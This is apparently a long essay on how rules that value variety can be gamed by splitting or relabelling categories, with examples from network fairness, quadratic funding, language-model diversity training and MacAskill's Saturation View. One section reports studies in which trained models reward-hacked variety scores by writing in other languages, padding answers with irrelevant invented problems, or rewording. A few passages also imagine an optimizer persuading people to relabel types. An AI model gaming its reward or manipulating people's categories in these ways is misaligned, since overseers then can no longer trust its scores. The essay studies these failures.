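Suppose two people share a link, and one opens nine connections while the other opens one. Each connection gets a tenth of the capacity, so the first person gets 90%. With k connections against one, the first person's share is k/(k + 1), the same share that games received under the logarithm when somebody listed k sorts of game. Any strictly concave curve gives this result if it is applied to all connections alike, because its slopes are equal only at equal amounts, so each connection gets an equal part of the link. If the second person also opens nine connections, each person gets half of the link, as they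 would with one connection each, but the link now carries eighteen connections instead of two.

Briscoe (2007), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, rejected the idea of fairness between connections, because it is like calling food rations fair when all the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. People can gain by opening more connections, and also by keeping them open for longer. Briscoe illustrates the second problem with a refugee camp where each loaf of bread is shared equally among the people in the queue, and one person joins every queue. File-sharing programs were already exploiting both loopholes, and some internet providers had responded by capping data volumes or by inspecting traffic and slowing down particular programs.

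The equipment that divides the capacity can't easily tell which connections belong together. A router may be handling traffic from distant networks, and hundreds of accounts can share one internet address. In *why fair sharing?*, a message to an engineering mailing list, Wroclawski (2007) quotes Sergey Gorinsky making the same point. Gorinsky wanted fairness to apply to the humans behind the traffic, but thought this would need a very different network.

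Briscoe instead proposes holding each user responsible for the congestion they cause, measured as their data rate times the fraction of data lost, added up over time. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450, a tenth of the data is lost. After half a second, the users have caused 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. If the second user splits the traffic into three connections of 100 kilobits per second, each connection causes 5 kilobits of congestion, for the same total of 15. The user gains nothing by splitting because the measure is linear, as the theorem about creditors implies.

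This scheme still uses the logarithm, but applies it to users rather than to connections. Kelly's analysis gave each user a weight, w, so that the sum contains w log x, and the weight matched the cost the user was willing to bear. A user with a weight of 1 who opens nine connections has to divide that weight among them, so together they get no more than a single connection would. Briscoe thinks that this result had undermined equal shares for connections ten years earlier, and that engineers hadn't noticed. The scheme doesn't require congestion charges, since a provider could include an allowance in a flat monthly fee.

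Briscoe's draft expired without becoming an internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes those standards, later published experimental specifications for revealing how much congestion each sender causes, but providers have not widely adopted them. Other changes have reduced the problem in particular places. Since 2015, the HTTP/2 protocol has let a browser send many requests to a website over one connection instead of the six or so that browsers used to open. A traffic manager called CAKE, used in some home routers, can divide capacity first among devices and then among each device's connections, so that nine connections from one laptop get no more capacity than one connection from another. This works in a home because the router can distinguish the devices, but a person can still get a larger share by using two laptops.

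The same arithmetic applies to rules for valuing outcomes, but the same remedy may not. Engineers who disagree about how to share a link can look for a better unit than the connection, because they can agree that connections matter only because of the people using them. Nothing comparable helps decide whether chess and Go are one type or two. The motives also differ, since someone who opens nine connections takes capacity from a neighbour, while an optimizer that adds variants of music is trying to produce the best world according to its rule.

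### Giving through many accounts

Quadratic funding is a method for dividing a pool of money among projects that benefit many people, such as free software. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. If a project receives contributions c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>, its total funding is

F = (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … + √c<sub>n</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The pool pays the difference between F and what the contributors gave. F is the power mean with p = 0.5, but without dividing by the number of accounts, so it rises as that number grows.

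A project with a single contribution of 100 receives 100, with no subsidy. If a hundred people give 1 each, the project receives 10,000, of which 9,900 comes from the subsidy pool. The rule is designed this way because a project with many supporters probably benefits many people, each of whom would otherwise be tempted to let the others pay.

The square root has a more exact justification. If S is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, the project's funding rises at the rate S/√c<sub>i</sub> when contributor i gives slightly more than c<sub>i</sub>. A self-interested contributor stops giving when another unit of their own money would bring them one unit of benefit. At that point, one more unit of project funding is worth √c<sub>i</sub>/S to them. These values add up to exactly 1 across all contributors, so the last unit of funding is worth what it costs.

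That argument fails if one person controls several accounts. A contribution of 100 spread evenly over k accounts produces

(k√(100/k))<sup>2</sup> = 100k.

With 100 accounts, one person produces the same 10,000 units of funding as a hundred real supporters. Each unit that person gives adds 100 units of funding, so they will keep giving until another unit of funding is worth only a hundredth of a unit to them.

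A real pool is limited, which reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. Suppose two projects share a pool of 1,000 in proportion to the subsidies that the formula assigns them. One has a hundred genuine donors who each give 1. The other has a single donor who gives 100, and it gets none of the pool. If that donor splits the donation equally among 100 accounts, each project gets 500. With k accounts, the donor's project gets 1,000(k − 1)/(98 + k), or at most 10 per extra account. An identity check that cost the donor 10 per extra account would remove the profit in this example. The check would have to cost more if the pool were larger or there were fewer genuine donors.

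Gitcoin, which has used quadratic funding to support open-source software since 2019, asks donors for evidence that they are separate people, such as established accounts on other services. Organisers can also look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Buterin suggested building a similar test into the formula. Multiplying out the square gives the contributions themselves plus 2√(c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>) for every pair of accounts, so the whole subsidy comes from pairs. Buterin's version multiplies each pair's subsidy by

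M/(M + the pair's overlap),

where the overlap is the sum of √(c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>) over all the projects that both accounts support, and M is a number the organisers choose. No pair can then attract more than 2M, however much it gives. With M = 1, the hundred accounts that each give 1 to the same project attract 4,950 instead of 9,900. The hundred genuine supporters lose just as much, and somebody who creates more accounts still gets more pairs.

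Under a square-root funding rule, someone can gain a lot of money by splitting a contribution among fake accounts. But the organisers know they want to count people, and whether a hundred accounts belong to one person is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find. A rule for valuing outcomes has a further problem, because people could know everything about two pieces of music and still disagree about whether they belong to the same type.

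### Testing language models for variety

Language models often give nearly the same answer when people ask them the same question repeatedly. To measure this, researchers have to divide the answers into types. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different types if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one type.

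The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to recognise equivalent answers, and tested it on the other 100. To sort ten answers to a prompt into classes of equivalent answers, the model compares each new answer with a random member of each existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

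One of the benchmark's scores counts the classes. Another combines variety with quality, and gives full credit to the first answer in a class and none to others in the same class. Value diminishes much more sharply here than in MacAskill's version, which gives early copies almost full credit. The score also gives each successive answer less weight, because a reader may stop asking for more. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2 out of 10.

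Several leading models of the time did little better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten and scored 2.36. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and scored 3.27. Asked five times for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota each time. The small model Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers but scored only 2.81, since many of them were poor. When three of the leading models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

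The classifier makes many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report its accuracy as 79% in their main text and 71% in an appendix, each measured on 100 pairs. Accuracy counts two kinds of error, but only wrongly separating equivalent answers makes a model look more varied. If the classifier did this one time in five, and its errors were independent, it would sort ten equivalent answers into about two classes on average. Some models in the study scored lower than that, so the classifier probably separates very similar answers less than one time in five.

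### Rewarding variety during training

Measuring variety with an imperfect classifier is fairly safe as long as nobody trains a model to raise the score. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to raise such a score. Their method, Darling, has a model write eight answers to each prompt. It multiplies each answer's quality score by its variety score, the fraction of the other seven answers that a classifier classifies as different from it. For example, if a model wrote only four jokes about programming and two of them played on the word "bug", each of those two would differ from two of the other three and get a variety score of 2/3.

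If a class contains c of the eight answers, and all are equally good, the variety scores in that class add up to c(8 − c)/7. This total is 1 for a single answer, 1.71 for two and 2.29 for four, after which it falls, reaching zero when all eight answers are in one class. If the classifier wrongly splits those eight into two classes of four, their combined total is 4.57.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table compares Darling with training for quality alone. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, used as a judge, rates the model's answer above an older model's, after a correction for length.

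| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The last column comes from NoveltyBench, and Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on the same human labels. Their classifier agreed with people on 78% of test pairs, about as often as NoveltyBench's did. If the two classifiers make similar mistakes, a model could learn to exploit one and also do well on the other, so these gains in variety may be overstated.

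Mathematics provides a better test, because a program can check whether an answer is correct without knowing its type. Here Darling used a second classifier, whose labels matched those of a larger language model on 89% of 200 test pairs. Across four competitions, the smaller of two Qwen models had a 61.0% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts after training with Darling, compared with 53.4% after training for correctness alone. Its chance of success on a single attempt was also higher, at 26.9% compared with 23.4%, so the variety in its solutions was evidently useful.

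Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a language model to judge whether two solutions share a strategy. Two solutions to x<sup>2</sup> − 5x + 6 = 0 that use the quadratic formula should count as the same strategy, even if one has more steps written out. Factoring is a different strategy. The method then multiplies each solution's effect on training by 1/c<sup>α</sup>, where c is the number of solutions that use its strategy and α is between 0 and 1.

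A class of c equally good solutions has a total weight of c × 1/c<sup>α</sup> = c<sup>1−α</sup>. Apart from a constant, this is the same family of power curves that produced mixtures of music and games, with α in place of η. At α = 0.5, a judge that mistakenly split one strategy into two equal classes would increase that strategy's total weight by 41%. The weights also apply to wrong solutions, so a model that makes the same mistake four times gets a smaller penalty for each.

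Hu and colleagues tested a Qwen model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and averaged its success rate over limits of 1 to 64 attempts. The average was 13.1% before training, 11.6% after ordinary training and 16.0% after training that gave extra weight to rare strategies. On the mathematics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, with up to 256 attempts, the model trained with the extra weight did no better than the original, though the one given ordinary training did worse.

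### How models gamed the variety rewards

Li and colleagues also tried replacing their classifier with a simpler measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. In mathematics, the model often raised this score by writing in another language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. In one solution, it gave its final answer and then discussed what it had supposedly learned from the exercise. The model's success rate on a single attempt was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% achieved by a model trained only for correctness.

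*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The researchers converted each whole answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and rewarded sets of answers whose vectors pointed in different directions. The model learned to solve a problem correctly, earning the reward for correctness, and then add irrelevant material. For example, after counting a girl's gold and silver coins, it started on an unrelated question about powers of five.

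Chen and colleagues then rewarded variety only to the extent that an answer resembled the question. The model padded its answers with irrelevant material that sounded relevant. For example, it worked out how long a man called Bobby spent on breaks at the office, then invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The padding stopped when a separate model rated the quality of the entire response instead of only checking the final answer.

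Other researchers restrict which responses can earn the variety reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives it only to correct solutions, because being different is much easier than solving a hard problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) requires each response to pass a quality threshold suited to the prompt, and then measures its distance from the most similar alternative. Using the most similar alternative prevents one very unusual response from making a group of near-copies look varied. These restrictions work well against nonsense, but the 98 variants of music would pass any reasonable quality test because each is almost as good as the original.

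Whether plain rewording can fool a learned classifier is less clear. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a test that rewrites answers without changing their content and counts how often the classifier classifies them as new. One of Darling's examples suggests that it might. The user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is needed. Before training, the model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with a different sales pitch each time. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but they are the same answer to a user who wanted only the name of a shop.

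*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises variety bonuses in general because the resulting behaviour depends heavily on the chosen measure of variety. It proposes giving the system a range of possible reward functions, so that varying its behaviour is a sensible response to not knowing which one is right. Armstrong's robot also varied its behaviour because it was unsure of its goal, though it needed diminishing rewards as well.

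These experiments are the closest of the four cases to an optimizer exploiting a valuing rule, because training searches for whatever scores highest. They show that a model can find easy ways to produce variety without anyone intending it to, and that a classifier with an error rate of about one in five can still do more good than harm. However, training on 10,000 prompts is a weak search compared with one that redesigns a civilisation. The researchers also wanted variety because it helps readers or solves more problems, so they could recognise bad variety by checking measures such as the success rate, which someone who values variety for its own sake can't do.

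### Spreading choices over a menu

People can respond to categories much as these rules do, even when nobody rewards them for it. In 2001 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported a survey in which university employees divided their retirement savings between two funds. One group chose between a stock fund and a bond fund. For a second group, a balanced fund of half stocks and half bonds replaced the bond fund, and for a third it replaced the stock fund. Anyone who wanted a particular share in stocks could have at least partly made up for the different options by dividing their money differently. The table compares the average choices with an even split between the two funds.

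| Funds on offer | Stocks under an even split | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock fund and bond fund | 50% | 54% |
| Stock fund and balanced fund | 75% | 73% |
| Bond fund and balanced fund | 25% | 35% |

The menu changed the share in stocks by up to 38 percentage points. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because people in the second group couldn't go below 50% and people in the third couldn't go above it. But a person who wanted 54% in stocks could have come close to that in every group.

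The logarithmic rule would also split the money evenly, but the employees weren't necessarily maximising a sum of logarithms. An even split is an easy choice for someone who has no strong opinion and wants to avoid a bad mistake.

Benartzi and Thaler saw a similar pattern in actual pension plans. Pilots at the airline TWA, whose plan offered five stock funds and one bond fund, held 75% of their savings in stocks. Employees of the University of California, whose plan offered one stock fund and four bond funds, held 34%. The two groups differ in many other ways, and employees may take a long list of stock funds as a hint from their employer. Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang later examined the records of more than half a million savers and found a much weaker connection. Most people used only three or four funds however many their plan offered, and the proportion of stock funds on the list had little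 effect on how much they held in stocks. They did tend to divide their money evenly among the funds they picked.

Psychologists use the term "partition dependence" for the influence of grouping on choice. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports it in people dividing money among beneficiaries, scheduling enjoyable experiences over future periods and choosing from menus. In one experiment, participants chose several sweets from three bowls that held four kinds between them. They tended to spread their choices over the bowls as well as over the kinds. An even split among the bowls would give a third of the choices to each kind with its own bowl and a sixth to each of the two kinds sharing a bowl, while an even split among the kinds would give each a quarter.

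Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three more experiments with the same design as that experiment, with 300 participants in total, and found no clear sign that the bowls mattered. They don't doubt that partition dependence exists, since other researchers have seen it in many settings. The settings Williams (2020) lists are snacks, imaginary purchases of wine, and hypothetical gifts to charities and financial aid. But putting sweets in separate bowls may be too weak a way to suggest categories to people who already know which sweets they like.

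This would fit two of Fox and colleagues' own results. Grouping had less influence on people who had more experience distinguishing the options, and on people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. The effect therefore seems to be largest when people have little other basis for choosing.

*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a similar pull towards even division outside spending, when people judge how likely different events are. Someone who estimates separate chances for drizzle, downpour and dry weather may therefore give rain a higher total chance than someone asked only about rain and dry weather. Here the grouping has clearly caused a mistake, because the weather doesn't depend on how the options are listed.

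Menu designers can exploit the tendency on purpose. *Naive allocation*, an encyclopedia entry on behavioural economics, describes listing fruits and vegetables under separate headings while putting sweets and biscuits under one. Diners who spread their choices over the headings then eat more healthily. The menu designer has better intentions than an optimizer that persuades people to list a variant of music as a new type, but both influence the result by changing the categories.

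None of these participants was judging whole worlds, and most were dividing small or imaginary sums. Spreading savings or snacks can also be sensible for reasons other than the value of variety, such as limiting risk or not knowing what one will want next week. Still, grouping seems to matter most when people have no experience of the decision, and few have any experience of deciding what a civilisation should do with its resources. People asked to divide those resources among music, chess and Go might well give more to games than people asked to divide them between music and games.

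## Giving each type a size

If a rule applies the same curve to every listed type, games get more resources when somebody lists chess and Go separately. One way to prevent this is to give each type a size, which is the share of all possible goods that it covers. If games have a size of 1/2 and somebody splits them into chess and Go, the sizes of the two new types must add up to 1/2.

Write w<sub>i</sub> for the size of type i and x<sub>i</sub> for the amount of it in the world, and let the sizes add up to 1. The score is

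V = w<sub>1</sub>f(x<sub>1</sub>/w<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>f(x<sub>2</sub>/w<sub>2</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>f(x<sub>n</sub>/w<sub>n</sub>).

The curve now applies to x<sub>i</sub>/w<sub>i</sub>, the density of a good, meaning its amount per unit of size. Multiplying the result by w<sub>i</sub> gives large types more weight than small ones.

Suppose somebody splits a type of size w, containing an amount x, into two halves. Each half has size w/2 and contains x/2, so its density is still x/w, and the two terms add up to

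(w/2)f(x/w) + (w/2)f(x/w) = wf(x/w),

which is the original term. The parts can also be unequal, as long as each part's share of the contents matches its share of the size. For example, if f(x) = 2√x, a world with 50 units of music and 45 of games scored 27.6 under the old rule, and 33.1 after a split of games into equal amounts of chess and Go. If music and games each have a size of 1/2, it scores 19.5 both before and after.

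With sizes included, the best share of resources for each type is proportional to

w<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub><sup>(1−η)/η</sup>,

where e<sub>i</sub> is the type's efficiency and a higher η means that value diminishes faster. Under the logarithm (η = 1), efficiency drops out and the sizes alone determine the split. If music has a size of 1/2 and chess and Go have 1/4 each, 100 units of resources divide 50/25/25. Games get half the budget however many sorts of game are on the list.

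This also stops an optimizer from gaining by adding 98 versions of music with an imperceptible hum. If ordinary music and the variants together have a size of 1/2, games keep 47.4% of the budget under the square root, as they did before anyone listed the variants. This works only if the variants' sizes come out of music's original size. If all 100 types have equal sizes, games fall back to 0.9%.

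### Uneven splits

A split can still change the score if the parts have different densities. Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least as high as the average of the function. If parts a and b have sizes adding up to w and contents adding up to x, it gives

w<sub>a</sub>f(x<sub>a</sub>/w<sub>a</sub>) + w<sub>b</sub>f(x<sub>b</sub>/w<sub>b</sub>) ≤ wf(x/w).

Splitting a type can therefore lower a world's score but can no longer raise it. If all 45 units of games are chess, listing chess and Go separately, with a size of 1/4 each, reduces the score from 19.5 to 16.7 because the finer list takes the lack of Go into account.

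With the logarithm, the loss from an uneven mixture has a standard name. Let B be the total budget and r<sub>i</sub> the share of it that goes to type i. Then

V = log B − (w<sub>1</sub>log(w<sub>1</sub>/r<sub>1</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>log(w<sub>n</sub>/r<sub>n</sub>)) + a constant,

where the constant depends on the sizes and efficiencies but not on the split. The sum in brackets is the relative entropy between the sizes and the actual shares, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the shares equal the sizes and positive otherwise. For a fixed budget, the score is therefore minus the relative entropy, apart from a constant.

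Suppose 50 units go to music, 40 to chess and 10 to Go, with sizes of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The relative entropy is 0.112, so the world is only as good as one with 89.4 units split ideally. If chess and Go are merged into one type, games, the relative entropy falls to zero, because games have a size of 1/2 and receive half the units.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) study the general form of this comparison in *Information Measures*. For two sets of shares p and q, an f-divergence is the sum of terms q<sub>i</sub>f(p<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Merging categories, or relabelling them at random, cannot increase an f-divergence. With three or more categories, f-divergences are the only measures that have this property and add up one term per category. With two categories, other measures also meet both conditions, such as the squared difference between the shares,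 which earlier proofs had overlooked.

Turning a concave value curve upside down makes it convex, so the amount by which a world falls short of the best score for its total contents is an f-divergence between its contents and the sizes. A measure of this shortfall that has one term per type and never increases when types are merged almost has to take the size-weighted form. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shows that if the curve is strictly convex and both types are present, merging them lowers the divergence exactly when their densities differ.

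### What the sizes leave open

The next table shows the share of resources that games should get if they yield 0.9 per unit and music yields 1.0.

| Total size of games | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 1/2 | 47.4% | 50% | 51.3% |
| 2/3 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 9/10 | 89.0% | 90% | 90.5% |

The best mixture closely matches whatever sizes people choose, and under the logarithm it matches them exactly. The old rule is the special case in which every type has a size of 1, so each new entry on the list adds to the total size. The disagreement over whether chess and Go are one type or two becomes a disagreement over how large games are compared with music. This is some progress, because people who agree on the sizes can use lists of different lengths and still recommend the same mixture of music and games.

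Sizes also don't reveal a lack of variety within a type. Suppose music, with a size of 1/2, has 50 equally large styles, and all 50 units of music in the world belong to one of them. Under 2√x, the world scores 19.5 if the list stops at music and 10.9 if it includes the styles. With the shorter list, the best plan is to produce only the most efficient style. Broader types now raise the score, so an optimizer would try to persuade people to merge types instead of splitting them. It could still disguise music as games.

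Listing ever narrower types doesn't solve this. A world with 100 units of a single type scores 20 if that type is the only one, 2 if it is one of 100 equal types, and 0.2 if it is one of 10,000. In a continuous space, where each exact type has a size of zero, every world with finitely many lives would score zero unless each life also counted towards similar types.

### Sizes on a continuous scale

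A continuous space also makes it harder to choose the sizes. Suppose music varies only in tempo, from 60 to 240 beats per minute, and slow music is anything up to 120. If equal ranges of beats per minute have equal sizes, slow music makes up a third of the total. But a musician could just as well describe the same pieces by the length of a beat, which ranges from 1 second to a quarter of a second. On that scale, slow music runs from 1 second to half a second, which is two thirds of the total. If every doubling of tempo has the same size, slow music makes up half.

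Under the logarithm, slow music would get a third, two thirds or a half of the music budget depending on the scale, although the music is the same in all three cases. Once somebody has given each region of music a size, they can translate the sizes from one scale to another without changing any world's score. The problem arises when they choose the sizes by treating equal lengths on a scale as equally large, because lengths that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others can make almost any assignment of sizes look even.

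### Bertrand's chords and Jaynes's straws

Probability theory has the same problem. The principle of indifference tells people to give alternatives equal probabilities if they know of no reason to favour one over another. In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand applied it to an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. If somebody draws a chord of the circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of spreading the probability evenly give three answers:

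- 1/2, if the distance from the chord to the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius.
- 1/3, if one end of the chord is fixed and every direction from it is equally likely.
- 1/4, if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argues that the question has only one answer, 1/2. He imagines somebody tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify which way an observer is facing, how large the circle is or where it lies, so if it has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on any of these. Because direction doesn't matter, the probability density of the midpoint depends only on its distance r from the centre. Because size doesn't matter, the density is proportional to r<sup>q−2</sup> for some positive number q, which excludes the method with random directions and makes the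 chance of a long chord (1/2)<sup>q</sup>. Finally, a straw that crosses one circle can also cross another circle slightly to the side, and the same distribution fits both only if q = 1.

Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the 128 tosses that hit it matched the prediction closely. Jaynes argues that, in general, we should be indifferent between problems that differ only in unstated details, instead of relying on intuition about which events are equally likely.

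Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can also produce the other two answers. Suppose somebody throws a dart with a straw attached, then turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle slightly changes the chord but leaves the midpoint where it was. Requiring that position not matter then gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4. A third procedure, which uses a spinner to choose a point on the circumference and then a direction from it, gives 1/3. The symmetry has a definite mathematical form only after somebody has chosen a procedure.

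The philosopher Nicholas Shackel makes a related objection in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. Bertrand's question doesn't involve straight lines that run through several circles at once, he points out, so Jaynes has solved a narrower problem about straws. Indifference over a continuous set requires a measure of which parts of the set are equal, and the set of chords has no natural measure. Averaging over all possible measures doesn't help, because the average requires a measure over the measures. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes the principle of indifference to require only that rotating the circle make no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then allowed.

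Using symmetry to set the sizes of types has the same weakness. If multiplying every tempo by the same number shouldn't change the size of any region, then each doubling of tempo must have the same size. But if adding the same number of beats per minute to every tempo shouldn't change any size, then equal ranges of beats per minute must have equal sizes. Deciding which change is irrelevant to variety already requires a judgement about what variety is. On a short list, treating chess and Go as interchangeable gives them equal sizes, while treating music, chess and Go as interchangeable gives each a third, which brings back counting types. No experiment like tossing straws can check the answer either.

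Jaynes admits that the method doesn't clearly apply to every problem. In one example, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and the question is how likely it is to be at least three quarters wine. If every proportion of wine is equally likely, the answer is 1/2, and if every ratio of water to wine is equally likely, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspects that the question leaves out so much that no answer would stay the same however the missing details were filled in. Tempo is more like the wine problem than the chord problem, because its two descriptions are equally accurate and there is no reason to prefer either.

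A measure of distance between types would narrow the choice. In *The maximum entropy of a metric space*, Leinster and Roff (2019) use only distances to find the most spread-out distribution. They prove that one distribution maximises a family of diversity measures at once. That distribution depends on the unit of distance, so they multiply all the distances by larger and larger numbers and take the limit, which they call the uniform measure. On a line segment, this is ordinary length, so slow music would get a third of the weight if distance is measured in beats per minute, and half if it is measured in doublings of tempo. On a finite list, every type gets the same weight however close some of them are, so music, chess and Go again get a third each.

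### Measure and cap density in the Saturation View

MacAskill's Saturation View uses sizes in a continuous space of types. Forethought's draft gives the space a measure μ, which says how large each region is, and a cap density C(s), the most value per unit of measure that the location s can hold. For positive wellbeing, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) dμ(s),

where I(s) is the wellbeing that counts at s, including some from similar types, and φ is a concave curve that rises from 0 towards 1. A region where I is constant contributes φ(I) times the region's size, with C included in the size. Drawing a boundary through the region therefore changes nothing. The value of the best world can't exceed the integral of C, which the draft requires to be finite even if the space itself is infinitely large.

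The match with the size-weighted formula is exact if I is a density, like x/w. The draft mentions an optional condition that would make it one, which is that each life or experience has a fixed total effect to spread over the types it reaches. Without the condition, the measure μ and the cap density C are partly interchangeable, so doubling μ in a region and halving C there leaves every score the same. The draft notes that C could be folded into the measure. With the condition, the same change would spread each life's effect more thinly and could lower the score.

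MacAskill also relies on the sizes to avoid the repugnant conclusion. He assumes that barely good lives or experiences, however numerous, can fill only regions with less total value than the regions better ones can fill. One defence of this assumption is that the measure is part of the ethical theory, so people may choose it to fit their considered judgements, including the judgement that the conclusion is repugnant.

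MacAskill's other defence is meant to rely less on that judgement. MacAskill argues that the range of barely positive wellbeing is tiny compared with the rest on any intuitively reasonable measure, and that the amount of variety in a range is probably at least roughly proportional to its size. The barely positive range is tiny if equal differences in wellbeing have equal sizes. But if every doubling has the same size, the range from 0.01 to 100 contains about 13 doublings, while the range from 0 to 0.01 contains infinitely many. Most people would probably reject the doubling scale because it implies endless variety among lives that are almost worthless. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting it, but it is a judgement about which variety is worth having, so this defence relies on the same kind of judgement as the first.

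## Replacing sharp types with degrees of similarity

Giving each type a size stops people from raising a world's score by relisting its contents, but the boundaries between types are still sharp. Two pieces of music on opposite sides of a boundary count as completely different, even if nobody can tell them apart. MacAskill's Saturation View removes these boundaries. Each life or experience counts fully towards its own exact type and partly towards similar types, and it adds less value when there are many others like it.

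Forethought's draft compares the space of types to a colour wheel in the dark, with a light pointing at each spot. A new experience adds current to the light at its own hue and to the lights nearby. Each extra unit of current brightens a spot by less than the one before, and the brightness approaches a maximum that it never reaches. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel.

### The formal statement

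The space of all types, T, has a distance d(t, s), which is smaller for more similar types, and a measure μ, which gives each region a size. A world is a finite list of instances, and instance i has type t<sub>i</sub> and wellbeing u<sub>i</sub>.

A function f first converts wellbeing into intensity, which corresponds to the current in the lights. By default, f(u) = u for positive wellbeing, though a concave f would give extra weight to people who are worse off. Negative wellbeing has its own intensity, so the formulas here cover only positive wellbeing.

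The intensity then spreads to similar types. The reach R(u) is the distance at which an instance with wellbeing u stops counting, and it may grow with u but never shrinks. A second function, κ (kappa), describes how the contribution fades. It equals 1 at a distance of zero, never rises, and is 0 from the limit of the reach onwards. Together they give the kernel

σ<sub>u</sub>(t, s) = κ(d(t, s)/R(u)),

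which is the fraction of its full intensity that an instance of type t adds at type s. If κ(r) = 1 − r, for example, a type halfway to the limit receives half of the intensity. The fading doesn't have to be gradual, so κ could also stay at 1 until the limit and then drop to 0.

Adding up the contributions of all n instances gives the total intensity at s:

I(s) = f(u<sub>1</sub>)σ<sub>u<sub>1</sub></sub>(t<sub>1</sub>, s) + … + f(u<sub>n</sub>)σ<sub>u<sub>n</sub></sub>(t<sub>n</sub>, s).

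Finally, the concave curve φ turns intensity into brightness, which gives the same formula for the value of the world as before:

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) dμ(s),

where C(s) is the cap density, the most value per unit of size that s can hold.

MacAskill calls any rule of this form a "lumination" view. The Saturation View adds an upper limit on reach, R<sub>max</sub>, and requires that no single type come close to lighting the whole space. Write ν(E) for the most value that a region E can hold, which is the integral of C over E. For some fixed α above zero, the types within R<sub>max</sub> of any type t must satisfy

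ν(types within R<sub>max</sub> of t) ≤ ν(T) − α.

A monoculture therefore falls short of the highest possible value by at least α, however many copies it contains. Another assumption limits how much value barely good lives can add. According to Forethought's replies to readers, an earlier version of the theory used "similarity-based discounting" instead, but MacAskill found what he considered serious problems with it.

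### A world with nine cells

The draft illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for barely good or barely bad experiences, which affect only that cell. Each of the other eight types divides its wellbeing equally among its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones (four cells in total for a corner type, six for a type in the middle of a side). The score is the sum of φ(x) = x/(x + 1) over the nine cells.

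If a world has 12 units of wellbeing, all in one corner type, each of the four cells gets 3 units and the score is 4 × 0.75 = 3. If each of the four corner types has 3 units instead, each corner sends 0.75 to every cell it reaches. The corner cells then hold 0.75 each, the side cells get something from two corners and hold 1.5, and the centre gets something from all four and holds 3. The score is

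4 × 0.429 + 4 × 0.6 + 0.75 ≈ 4.86.

The next table compares other ways of placing the same 12 units.

| Types in the world | Score |
|---|---|
| One corner | 3.00 |
| Two corners on the same side, 6 units each | 3.90 |
| Two opposite corners, 6 units each | 4.35 |
| Four corners, 3 units each | 4.86 |
| All eight outer types, 1.5 units each | 4.98 |
| Middle of the top row and middle of the bottom row, 6 units each | 5.00 |

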